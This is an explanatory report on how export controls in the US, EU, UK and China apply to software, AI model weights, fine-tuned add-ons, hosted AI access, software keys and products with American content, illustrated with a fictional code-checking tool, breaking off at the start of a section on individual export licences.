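# Export Controls on Software, AI Model Weights and Related Services

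## What export controls cover and the two meanings of "licence"

Export controls are laws that limit what may leave a country, who may receive it and what the recipient may do with it. They cover weapons and a much larger class of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. For example, a laser that cuts car panels can also cut missile parts. A seller often needs the government's permission to send such an item abroad. In Britain, a seller who exports without it risks up to ten years in prison, according to the official guide *Export controls*.

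In export controls, an "item" can be a commodity (a physical good), software or technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For example, a finished turbine blade is a commodity, and the instructions for casting it are technology.

Software and technology can be exported without a physical shipment. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) defines "export" to include sending software or technology out of the EU by email or any other electronic means. The British guide lists phone calls, video conferences and face-to-face conversation among the ways to transfer technology. So a seller who lets a customer abroad download a program has probably exported it.

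Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su, writing in 2026 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe the primary aim of export controls as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and other sensitive items. They add that states also pursue other goals, which often compete. In the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress wanted to keep significant military help from reaching rivals, preserve American military superiority, promote human rights abroad and keep American firms competitive. Congress also acknowledged that controls that one country imposes alone are generally less effective when buyers can find the same item elsewhere. This matters a good deal for software, which is easy to copy and which many countries produce.

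### Four questions, in the order a seller meets them

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* begins with the facts that determine a seller's obligations. Four of these facts are relevant in every export control regime.

To classify an item, the seller looks for it on a control list, an official catalogue of items with technical descriptions. Each entry on the US list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is under the EAR but matches no entry gets the label EAR99. Sellers can choose to classify items themselves, but they are also entitled to ask BIS, which must answer. A seller who gets the classification wrong still needs any export licence that the correct one would have required.

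Whether an item needs an export licence can depend on where it is going. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The seller checks those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means the sale needs an export licence unless an exception applies.

*Who will receive it?* The relevant recipient is the end user, the person or company that will finally have the item, rather than a dealer or shipper on the way. Governments publish lists of parties that sellers may not supply, or may supply only with an export licence. BIS also asks about the recipient's other conduct, because sellers can be barred from supplying a company that finances a weapons project or forwards freight for one.

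An item that appears on no control list can still need an export licence because of its intended use. The EU's summary on its law portal, EUR-Lex, says the main cases are items that the buyer intends for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The British rule is similar. *UK strategic export controls*, the government's general guidance, tells exporters to apply for a licence if they have concerns about the end use or end user, or if officials have told them of such concerns.

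In the United States, the questions about the recipient and the use apply to everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items, so a seller has to answer them even if its product isn't on the control list.

If the answers mean that a licence is required, the seller next looks for a class-level authorisation, a standing permission that covers a class of exports without a separate application. The seller applies for an export licence only if none fits. Licensing officials therefore first see the item when an application arrives, unless the seller has already asked for a classification, and many sales never lead to an application.

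When officials receive a licence application, they consider much the same factors again. An exporter in the EU must tell the authorities the end user, the country of destination and the end use. Under the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), officials similarly weigh the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user, the end use and the exporter's credit record.

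### Two permissions with one name

Software sellers use "licence" to mean a product licence, which is the seller's permission for the buyer to use a program. For example, an engineering firm in Oslo might pay an American company for a licence that lets fifty engineers run a design program for a year. An export licence is the US government's permission for the American company to send the program to that firm.

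A product licence and an export licence can each exist without the other. Paying for a product licence does not make an unlawful export lawful, and an export licence does not entitle the Oslo firm to a fifty-first seat. Many sales of ordinary software need a product licence but no export licence. EU law mostly uses "authorisation" for the government's permission, which avoids the confusion. American and British officials say "licence", so it is clearer to write "export licence" in full.

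A commercial relationship with a customer does not give a seller legal permission to export to it, and confusing the two can be expensive. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, sells software that engineers use to design chips. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university is on the Entity List, the main US list of foreign parties that sellers may supply only under special restrictions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting software, hardware and chip-design items without an export licence, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The failure concerned the third question, who will receive the item.

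The terms of a product licence can affect whether the EAR applies. Most published software falls outside the EAR, and those terms help determine whether a release counts as public. A contract with a single buyer does not make software public.

### The main regimes

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum of 42 states that began work in 1996. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of the EU, but not China. They agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, and each state decides whether to allow a particular sale. The lists are not legally binding, but states copy much of their content into their national lists. Three narrower groups do similar work for nuclear items, missiles, and chemical and biological items.

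In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act authorizes export controls, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out the detailed rules. A separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act, covers weapons themselves. The EAR apply to American items even when they are abroad, and to some foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or were made using American technology or equipment.

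EU Regulation 2021/821 gives all member states one list, Annex I, while national authorities decide on export licence applications. Most entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other international export control groups. Because those groups work by consensus, a single member can block a new entry, and the European Commission has cited reports that Russia blocked entries for emerging technologies. The EU now also adds its own entries. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, the latest list, in force since 20 November 2026, extends those EU-only entries to more chips for data centres and more chipmaking equipment.

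Great Britain kept an older EU regulation when it left the EU and has added to it since, while Northern Ireland still follows the current EU one. Licence applications go to the Export Control Joint Unit. The Department for Business and Trade decides them, advised mainly by the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence.

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It covers services as well as goods and technologies, so as written it is broader than the American rules. Under a 2024 regulation, the Ministry of Commerce oversees which items count as dual-use and which destinations and end users may receive them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a translation of the regulation. Separate rules under the Foreign Trade Law govern the export of restricted technologies. Like the United States, China claims authority over some transfers between foreign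 countries. Maletta and Su describe its recent use of the controls as partly retaliatory, with the United States and Japan as the main targets.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

Legislators wrote most of these rules for machines, blueprints and ordinary programs. An AI model is a slightly unusual kind of software. Programmers write the code that defines its structure, or architecture, but most of what the model can do comes from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a legal commentary on a US list entry for weights that BIS has since removed, describes them as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. Someone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model without the developer's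 help.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A developer might train a general model on thousands of examples of faulty code with corrections. The result can be a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file, which is useless alone but changes the model's behaviour when a computer loads the two together. The add-on is cheap to make, and a company that could never have trained the original model can often make one.

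With hosted access, the buyer gets no copy of the model. The buyer's computer sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". This distinction became harder to maintain in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on two models from the AI developer Anthropic.

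Renting computing power is a different transaction from using a hosted model, though the two look similar. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a customer renting computing power uses the processing power of chips in someone else's data centre. That customer may well bring its own model and data. With a hosted model, the provider is selling use of the model.

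### One product in three forms

A fictional sale puts these pieces together. An American company makes a tool that reads a customer's source code and reports bugs and security holes. The tool relies on an AI model that the company has fine-tuned for the job. The buyer is a private company in a friendly country, say Norway. It appears on no government's list of restricted parties, and it wants to check the code of its own accounting software. The seller offers the product in three forms:

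- An installed program. The buyer downloads it, runs it on its own machines, and unlocks it with a software key, a string of characters that the seller issues after payment.
- A weights file with a fine-tuned add-on. The buyer gets the numbers themselves, loads them into its own systems, and can go on to modify them.
- A hosted service. The buyer uploads code to the seller's servers in the United States and receives a report. The program and the weights stay where they are.

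All three do the same job for the same customer, and the product licence might be almost identical in each case. Three of the four export questions also have the same answers, because the destination is friendly, the buyer is unlisted and the use is civilian. The fourth question is what the item is, and that depends on the form. The buyer receives a program and a key in one case, a large file of numbers in another, and in the hosted case perhaps nothing that export law would call an item.

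It is also unclear whether anyone in government has looked at the product. Officials may have written a list entry broad enough to cover it without knowing it existed. They may have examined the program itself because the seller asked for a classification or applied for an export licence. Or the seller may have read the list, concluded in good faith that nothing on it matched, and sent the download link without any official reviewing the product. The add-on might be only a week old, and next month's version will be different.

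A buyer's eligibility does not establish whether any official has reviewed the item being sold, or whether the law requires a review. It also leaves open whether an eligible buyer can receive an item that no authority has reviewed, lawfully or unlawfully.

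## How control lists decide whether software or technology is covered

To classify a product, a seller first determines whether the export control regime applies to it, then looks for a list entry that describes it, and then checks whether any note or definition releases it from that entry. In the United States, a product classified as EAR99 is still subject to the EAR, so the seller has to consider who the buyer is and how the product will be used. Those questions mostly do not apply to a program that is outside the rules altogether.

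American software is outside the EAR mainly when it is already public or when another agency controls it, as the State Department does with software for weapons.

### How to read a list entry

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, which collects the EAR's definitions, the US list has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear items and miscellaneous) to 9 (propulsion systems and space vehicles). Each category has the same five product groups: equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E).

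An ECCN packs this into five characters. For example, 3D001 covers software specially designed to develop or produce certain listed electronics:

- 3 is the category, electronics.
- D is the product group, software.
- 0 gives the main reason for control, in this case national security.
- The next digit can show that the United States maintains a control alone. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade rules, gives the example of 2A290, where the 9 marks a unilateral control based on a nuclear concern. The 0 in 3D001 has no such meaning.
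- 1 is a sequence number that distinguishes the entry from its neighbours.

Annex I of the EU regulation has the same layout as the US Commerce Control List and often uses the same codes, such as 3D001, because both lists take much of their content from the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Each US entry has four parts: a heading, the licence requirements, the available licence exceptions and a list of the items controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that some headings are only summaries, with the full description in the list of items. A seller who reads only the heading can therefore misclassify an item.

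### Software, technology and the word "required"

The American EAR and the European Annex I both define software as one or more programs or "microprograms" that are "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out, or that can be converted into a form a computer can carry out. The American and European definitions differ only in spelling.

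The definitions of technology differ more. The EU's Annex I defines it as "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods". The US definition omits "specific", says "an item" instead of "goods", and adds activities such as installation, repair and refurbishing. Since an item can be software, the information needed to develop a program can be technology in the United States. The EU definition alone would not cover that information, but some Annex I entries cover it by naming technology for listed software.

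Under both definitions, information counts as technology only if it relates to something that a person can develop, produce or use. An entry in group E normally covers the information only if that thing is also on the list. For example, instructions for casting a turbine blade need an export licence because of what the blade can do, but similar instructions for casting a saucepan do not.

Even then, the entries mostly cover only technology that is "required" for the listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. This excludes plenty of ordinary knowledge that is necessary to make the item, such as the textbook metallurgy used to make a turbine blade. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an imaginary product that is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C can achieve only 399 MHz,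 but adding methods D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology, even if nobody could build the product without the other three.

The EU applies the same idea through the General Technology Note in Annex I. Required technology stays controlled even when the customer plans to use it for an unlisted product, but the note exempts the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that authorities have already approved for export.

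Many software entries, including 3D001, depend on a similar phrase, "specially designed". The American definition has two steps. It first catches software whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, along with software for use in or with a listed commodity. It then releases some of that software, such as a program written for general purposes, with no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind. Documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, must establish that intent.

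A product's ability to serve a use is therefore weak evidence that it is specially designed for that use. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends an electrical signal that could in principle set off an explosive charge. The opener is not specially designed for explosives, because its range and encoding suit only garage doors. The same reasoning probably helps the makers of general-purpose AI models, because a model that can recognize tanks and thousands of other things in photographs is not specially designed for finding tanks.

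### Published and mass-market software

Unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once they are "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, material is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways to publish include posting a file on a public website, placing a document in an open library, and handing it out at a conference that the interested public can attend. Material available through a subscription that anyone can buy also counts.

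An open-weight model is one whose developer lets others download the weights. The weights count as published only if anyone may download them and pass them on. The MIT licence, a short licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material, should satisfy this. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under this licence in June 2026. Weights are not published if the developer sends them only to approved researchers who may not share them.

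Many licences for open models allow redistribution but ban certain uses, such as surveillance. The American test for whether a model counts as published concerns restrictions on dissemination rather than use, which favours the developer. A clause against passing the model to certain companies or countries would be harder to defend. Mondaq similarly concluded, when BIS briefly had an entry for weights, that the exclusion of open models would depend on the terms of their licences. Publication covers only what the developer releases, so training code that stays on the company's servers remains subject to the EAR.

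Section 734.7 has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication, and so do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Neither exception mentions AI models. A developer who sends weights privately to one carefully chosen foreign customer is exporting something subject to the EAR. If the developer instead posts the same file for everyone, including companies on the Entity List, the file is outside the EAR and no official has to review it first.

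Academic work has a related exclusion for the results of fundamental research. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* describes such research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Research that a company keeps to itself for commercial reasons does not qualify.

The EU equivalent of "published" is "in the public domain", which also requires that further dissemination be unrestricted. Annex I states that copyright restrictions do not take software out of the public domain, but the American text has no such sentence.

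Mass-market software is a separate case because a program can be on sale to everyone even though its product licence forbids copying. The General Software Note in Annex I exempts from control software that shops or websites sell to the public without restriction, if buyers can install it without substantial help from the supplier. This exemption does not cover encryption software. The American list has a note with much the same conditions, but the software stays on the list and the seller may use a licence exception for most destinations.

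### Who makes the decision

Sellers usually decide on their own whether their software or technology is covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes some general guidance for unclear cases in *Part 770* of its regulations.

A seller who remains unsure can ask BIS for a classification, or for a ruling on whether the product is subject to the EAR. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), that ruling applies only to the EAR's requirements. If the product might be a weapon or military software, the seller needs a commodity jurisdiction determination from the State Department, which decides which agency's rules apply. In the EU, sellers take such questions to their national authority.

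Asking the government for a ruling is mostly voluntary, but in a few situations the seller's own judgement is not enough. One of the releases from "specially designed" applies only if the item already has a commodity jurisdiction determination or a BIS classification that other agencies have cleared. Sellers of some encryption products must submit a classification request before they can use a class-level authorisation.

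A ruling is also less useful for a product that keeps changing, because it covers the product as the seller described it. A company that retrains its model every month has to judge for itself whether the ruling still applies.

### 0D521, an entry for AI software

BIS has written at least one entry that describes AI software by what it does. ECCN 0D521, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created, covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to images. The software had to be specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and of point clouds, which are sets of data points that map a surface. It also had to do all of the following:

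- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects in the imagery, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
- adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less;
- train the network to detect the object from the examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other imagery, by matching its rotational pattern.

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen trucks by hand and have the computer find the rest. The entry set no threshold for computing power and named no product, so each company had to compare its own software with the four functions. The control took effect on 6 January 2020, the day it was published, and *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software*, written by lawyers for Law360, told companies in the field to start classifying their software immediately.

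The law firm WSGR advised that software lacking any one of the four functions in the definition was probably not covered, but that separate programs that performed all four when combined probably were. A tool with the same purpose but a different kind of neural network would not have been covered. The control applied only to software, and BIS left 0E521, the matching entry for technology, empty.

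The code 0D521 shows that BIS meant the entry to be temporary. It belongs to the 0Y521 series, where Y stands for any of the five product group letters. BIS set up the series in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has a permanent place for them. Before adding an item, the Commerce Department must decide, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The geospatial software needed an export licence for every destination except Canada, and the only licence exception was for certain US government transactions.

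An item stays in the series for one year. BIS can grant two one-year extensions if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. For any further extension, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, must formally find that it serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish the finding. Without an extension or a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

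The United States submitted a proposal on the geospatial software to the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited meetings in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS used both extensions, which kept the control in place until 6 January 2023.

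The entry then seems to have lapsed without any announcement, and the geospatial software has almost certainly been EAR99 since January 2023. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the official table from June 2026, still contains the full description of the software, which could easily mislead a seller. But the table gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, and its amendment history ends with the extension of January 2022. It also still lists an epoxy that was due to become EAR99 in November 2016, so BIS evidently does not remove old entries.

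The 0Y521 series may still be useful for AI. Mayer Brown, a law firm writing for Mondaq in 2026, suggested that BIS could identify the technical features of AI models that concern it and publish them as a 0Y521 entry. This would give every developer the same notice, unlike a private letter to one company. The geospatial case partly supports the idea, since BIS could act without first seeking public comment. It also suggests that such a control may not last if other countries are slow to adopt it.

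### Are model weights software, technology or neither?

BIS added an entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the US control list in January 2025, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective on 19 November 2026 removed it. The removal did not settle whether weights are software or technology, which still matters because some rules apply to only one of the two. The mass-market notes, for example, do not apply to technology.

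One argument for calling weights software is that people use them like software. A buyer downloads the weights as a file, and a computer loads that file to run the model. Ordinary programs also contain tables of numbers, and nobody classifies those tables separately. However, a program is defined as a sequence of instructions, while weights are numbers that other instructions use in calculations and do not themselves instruct a computer to do anything.

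The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated model weights as technology, placing them in group E under a new entry, 4E091. The definition of technology gives this choice some support because it covers information in any form, including formulae, tables and "models", although Mayer Brown points out that this use of "models" dates to at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI. Weights are also plainly necessary to operate their model.

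But technology has to be information for some item, and that item is hard to identify here. If weights are the information needed to operate an AI model, the model must be something separate from its weights, presumably software. But little of the model is left without the weights. The same problem came up in June 2026, when the Commerce Department controlled two Anthropic models by letter. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

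In 2025, BIS clearly did not accept that weights are neither software nor technology. If they were neither, they would be hard to fit into the EAR at all, because the only remaining kind of item is a commodity, which means an article, material or supply. The EAR also do not always draw a sharp line between software and technology. For example, the exception for firearm files in § 734.7 applies to "software" or "technology" that is ready for a machine to use. Weights are similar, in that a machine can use them directly and a person can learn little by reading them.

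For an American seller, technology is probably the safer label for a bare weights file because BIS has used it. A package that combines weights with the code to run them also fits the definition of software fairly well. The technology label fits less well in the EU because the EU definition of technology refers to goods.

### Classifying the code checker

The fictional tool that checks a Norwegian company's accounting software for bugs can now go through the process in each of its three forms.

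The installed program is software, so the seller has to compare it with the entries in group D, especially those on encryption if the program encrypts anything. If the program wrote working attacks instead of reporting flaws, the seller would also need to compare it carefully with the entries on intrusion software. An ordinary code checker is not specially designed for attacks just because it could help an attacker find a way in. If no entry fits, the program is EAR99, and the seller can normally send it to this buyer without an export licence.

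The weights file and its fine-tuned add-on are also EAR99, although it is less certain whether they count as software or technology. If they are software, no entry in group D describes them. If they are technology, they are information for running the code checker or for improving accounting software, and neither is on the list. The seller does not publish the add-on, so it remains subject to the EAR even if anyone can download the underlying general model for free.

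The label would matter more for a model fine-tuned on confidential production data for a listed turbine blade, if its weights could reproduce the methods that give the blade its controlled performance. An entry for that blade's technology might then cover the weights, even though the list has no entry for weights in general.

With the hosted service, the program and weights have the same classification as before, but they stay in the United States. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether giving a foreign customer access to them is an export. The buyer also receives a report on its code, which could be technology under the American definition because it is information for developing software. This makes little difference for accounting software, because information about an EAR99 program is normally EAR99 too. A report on the control software of a listed machine tool would need more careful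 review.

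## How components, software keys and derived products are treated

Most products combine several items. A factory camera contains a sensor and a program, and an AI product may come with an add-on, a tokeniser and a software key. The seller has to know whether to classify the whole product, each part or both.

### Parts inside a larger product

In the United States, a part built into a machine is usually classified as part of that machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a bearing, which "loses its identity as a bearing" once installed. The export licence or exception for the machine then also covers the bearing, provided that the bearing is a normal component or was not installed to evade a licence requirement. A spare bearing needs its own classification, even if it is shipped with the machine.

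Encryption is the main exception for software. An encryption program keeps its own control status when it is part of a larger product, unless that product is specially designed for medical use.

Two uncontrolled parts can also make a controlled product. A computer fitted with motion control boards for machine tools may fall under 2B001, even if neither the computer nor the boards would need an export licence on their own.

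A part can need an export licence because of the product it completes, mostly under the test for "specially designed", which treats parts much as it treats software. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not count a part as specially designed if it is also used in an unlisted product already in production, such as a gasket that fits both a listed tractor and an ordinary pick-up truck. The test concerns use with a commodity, so it doesn't cover a plug-in merely because the plug-in works with a listed program.

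Under the EU's general note on components in Annex I, an unlisted product can need authorisation if a listed component is its principal element and someone could feasibly remove that component or use it for another purpose.

### Counting American content in foreign products

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, a foreign product normally stays outside the rules if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The limit falls to 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a short list of destinations that includes Cuba and Iran. This is the de minimis rule, and the calculation is:

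share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign product × 100

American content counts as controlled only if it would need an export licence to go to the same destination by itself. To decide this, the maker checks the Country Chart and the embargo rules but ignores the controls on particular end users and end uses. The share of controlled content in the same product can therefore differ by destination.

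Suppose a Norwegian company sells a factory camera for $10,000. It contains an American sensor worth $2,000 and comes with an American EAR99 program worth $1,200. The sensor would need an export licence for India but not for Japan, and both the sensor and the program would need one for Cuba.

| Destination | American content that counts | Share | Limit | Subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
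| Japan | None | 0% | 25% | No |
| India | Sensor, $2,000 | 20% | 25% | No |
| Cuba | Sensor and program, $3,200 | 32% | 10% | Yes |

If competition lowers the camera's market price to $7,500, the share for India rises to about 27%. The camera is then subject to the EAR for that sale, although its design has not changed. The company still has to classify the camera to find out whether it needs an export licence.

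The program can be included in this calculation because it is "bundled" with the camera and classified as EAR99. Bundled software is shipped with an item and configured for it, but need not be physically part of it. Bundled software that is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons would also qualify. The company would have to assess any other American software separately, so the camera could be outside the EAR while the program inside it still needed an export licence. This treatment of bundled software dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008).

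Foreign software that incorporates American software is subject to the same 10% and 25% limits. Its maker may count expected future sales as well as actual ones. For example, if a developer pays a single fee of $50,000 for a controlled American module and expects total sales of $1 million, the software's controlled American share is 5%.

For some products there is no minimum, and any amount of the relevant American content is enough. They include:

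- foreign encryption technology that incorporates listed American encryption technology;
- certain gas turbine technology that foreign engineers redraw, consult or mix with their own;
- products with certain American military or spacecraft parts, when they are going to an arms-embargoed country;
- some high-performance computers with controlled American chips, for certain destinations;
- some chipmaking equipment with American chips, for China and certain other destinations or buyers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes how BIS widened this group in December 2024.

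The de minimis percentages apply to products containing American encryption hardware or software only if the American part has met separate conditions, which sometimes include prior classification by BIS.

Companies do these calculations themselves and keep the records. For technology, the company must also send BIS a one-time report explaining its valuation. If BIS does not respond within thirty days, the company may rely on its figures. The report does not have to name the end user or the end use, so BIS may review the valuation without knowing who the buyer is.

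### Products made with American technology

Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign product can be subject to the EAR because of how its maker produced it, even if it contains nothing American. A direct product is the immediate result of using some technology or software. For example, a chip layout is a direct product of the design program that generated it.

The general version, which BIS calls the National Security rule, applies to an item located outside the United States if the answer at every step is yes:

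1. Did a foreign producer make the item directly with certain American technology or software? The technology or software must be of a kind for which BIS requires a written assurance, in which the recipient promises not to pass it or its products to certain countries. It is also enough if the item came from a plant, or from an essential machine in a plant, that is itself the direct product of such American technology.
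2. Is the item on the US control list for national security reasons?
3. Is it going to a country in Group D:1, E:1 or E:2? Group D:1 includes China, Russia and Vietnam.

For example, a Korean factory might use American process technology of this kind to make a listed sensor entirely from Korean parts. The sensor's American content is 0%, so it would not be subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule. The general rule still makes it subject to the EAR, whatever its price, if the factory sells it to a buyer in China, but does not apply to a sale to Norway.

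A foreign seller has to check both the de minimis rule and the direct product rule because they test different things. The de minimis rule depends on what the product contains and how much that content is worth. It does not count technology and source code that the maker used only to design or produce a commodity or program. The direct product rule concerns that earlier use and has no percentage threshold.

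BIS has also written special direct product rules for particular countries, companies and technologies. Some of them cover unlisted products. For instance, if a buyer's Entity List entry has a certain footnote, an ordinary item can be subject to the EAR because its maker used specified American software or technology.

Two rules from December 2024 combine the approaches. According to Squire Patton Boggs, they cover some foreign chipmaking equipment if it contains a chip of any value from a plant that uses the relevant American equipment.

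### Software keys, subscriptions and updates

Until December 2024, the EAR did not explain how to classify a software key. It had a rule on "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys for encrypted software, but an ordinary software key does not decrypt anything.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a key that lets a customer use a program now has the same ECCN as the program. A key for hardware goes in the matching software entry, so a key for a device under 5A992 falls under 5D992. If the product needs an export licence for a given buyer, so does the key. BIS mentioned chip-design programs as one reason for the change, since a customer in China may already have the program installed and need only a new key.

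The rule covers keys that renew a product licence as well as the initial key. Suppose the Norwegian accounting company buys the installed version of the code checker and receives a new key each January. The program is EAR99, so the key is too, and the seller can normally send it without an export licence. If BIS puts the company on the Entity List in June, the seller needs an export licence to send the next January's key, even though the company has used the program lawfully for years. If the company had bought a permanent key instead, the seller would have no later key to export.

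If the original sale needed an export licence, that licence normally covers the matching software keys until it expires, unless its terms exclude them. It does not cover upgrades.

The rule does not use the word "subscription", but it readily covers a subscription that requires a new key every month, because each key is a separate export. It is less clear how the rule applies when the program contacts the seller's server and keeps running as long as the customer has paid. BIS asked the public whether it should address other kinds of keys and access controls, but as of August 2026 the regulation still covered only software keys and access information.

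The new rule does not cover keys that switch on a dormant feature in a working product. BIS left them under its existing policies, which vary by category. The seller still has to be careful, because the extra feature may move the product into a stricter entry.

An update is new software, so the seller has to classify what it contains. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists software updates among the few things that can be exported after an equipment sale without a further licence, but the exception, in § 740.13(c) of the EAR, covers only updates that correct errors. A patch that stops the code checker from crashing would qualify, but a retrained model that finds twice as many security holes probably would not, because it adds capabilities. This makes no practical difference while the checker is EAR99 and the buyer is unlisted.

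An update can also be subject to the EAR when the original product was not. When the Norwegian camera maker ships its camera to India, the American program inside is part of a product that is outside the EAR. If the company later sends the customer a new version of that program by itself, the de minimis rule does not apply and the program is subject to the EAR. The program is EAR99, so it will usually need no export licence, but the company now has to check the buyer and the use.

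### The parts of an AI product

The EAR's scope rules and general definitions do not mention tokenisers, evaluation suites or reward models. They mention datasets once, in the rule on publication. A special direct product rule for model weights mentioned fine-tuning, but according to Holland & Knight, BIS removed that rule in November 2026. A seller therefore mostly has to infer how these items are treated from rules written for other items.

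It is also uncertain whether the parts of a model package merge into one item, as a bearing does with a machine. BIS's interpretation covers parts physically built into machines and equipment, and has no equivalent for files in a software package. A cautious seller would classify both the package and each part that a customer could use separately.

A fine-tuned add-on is probably a new item. Under a note to the definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new one, so an official classification of the base model would not necessarily cover the add-on. An add-on that a foreign company makes for an American model is a harder case, because the file contains only new weights created by the company, and no current rule specifies whether it still has American content.

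A complete set of fine-tuned weights is an easier case, because it is an altered copy of the American original. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats American software and technology as still American when a foreign company mixes them with its own, subject to the de minimis rule. There is no guidance on how much of a fine-tuned model's value to attribute to the base model. This rarely matters for now, because a base model that would need no export licence for the destination counts as zero in the de minimis calculation, and a published one is outside the EAR.

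A tokeniser divides text into pieces and gives each piece a number, so that the model can process it. The code is plainly software, but the accompanying table of pieces raises the same classification problem as weights, because it contains data and no instructions. A tokeniser would not normally count as cryptography, because the Bureau of Industry and Security limits that term to transformations that use secret parameters, and a tokeniser normally has none. Mondaq noted that the list's former entry for advanced model weights did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or ancillary code, and a tokeniser would most naturally count as ancillary code.

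Training data contains no instructions, so it is not software. If it is not technology either, it is not subject to the EAR. One could argue that any training data is technology because it is necessary to develop the model. A private collection of customer emails would then be technology, though only EAR99 if the model is unlisted. The content of the data matters more than its use in training, so confidential production records for a listed turbine blade may be controlled whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

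The unsettled question of whether weights are software or technology affects foreign companies that train models on controlled American data. If the weights are software, the data does not count as American content, because technology used to produce software is not "incorporated" in it. If the weights are technology, the data may well count, because the de minimis rule covers foreign technology "drawn from" controlled American technology. BIS has not said which reading it would apply to training.

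An evaluation suite is a set of test questions, usually with a program that scores the model's answers. The scoring program is software. The questions could be technology, because the EAR's definitions of development and production both include testing. For an ordinary model, they would be EAR99. A suite that tests whether a model can help design a weapon needs more care because its reference answers may contain listed technology.

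A reward model is a second AI model that scores the main model's answers during training, so that the main model learns to give higher-scoring ones. Customers don't need it to run the finished product, and developers often keep it in-house. A developer that sends one to a contractor abroad is exporting a set of weights, and it is again unclear whether those weights are software or technology. Some list entries cover software specially designed to develop other listed software, and one of those could apply to a reward model if the main model were on the list. If the main model is not listed, the reward model is most likely EAR99.

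## How an individual export licence checks the buyer and the item

Most of the software in the examples so far was EAR99, and sellers could usually export it without applying for a licence. When a seller does have to apply, officials review that particular sale before it happens.

Suppose an American company has written a program for designing turbine blades, and an engine maker in India wants to buy it. The program is on the control list, exporting it to India requires a licence, and no class-level authorisation covers it.

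### From filing to decision

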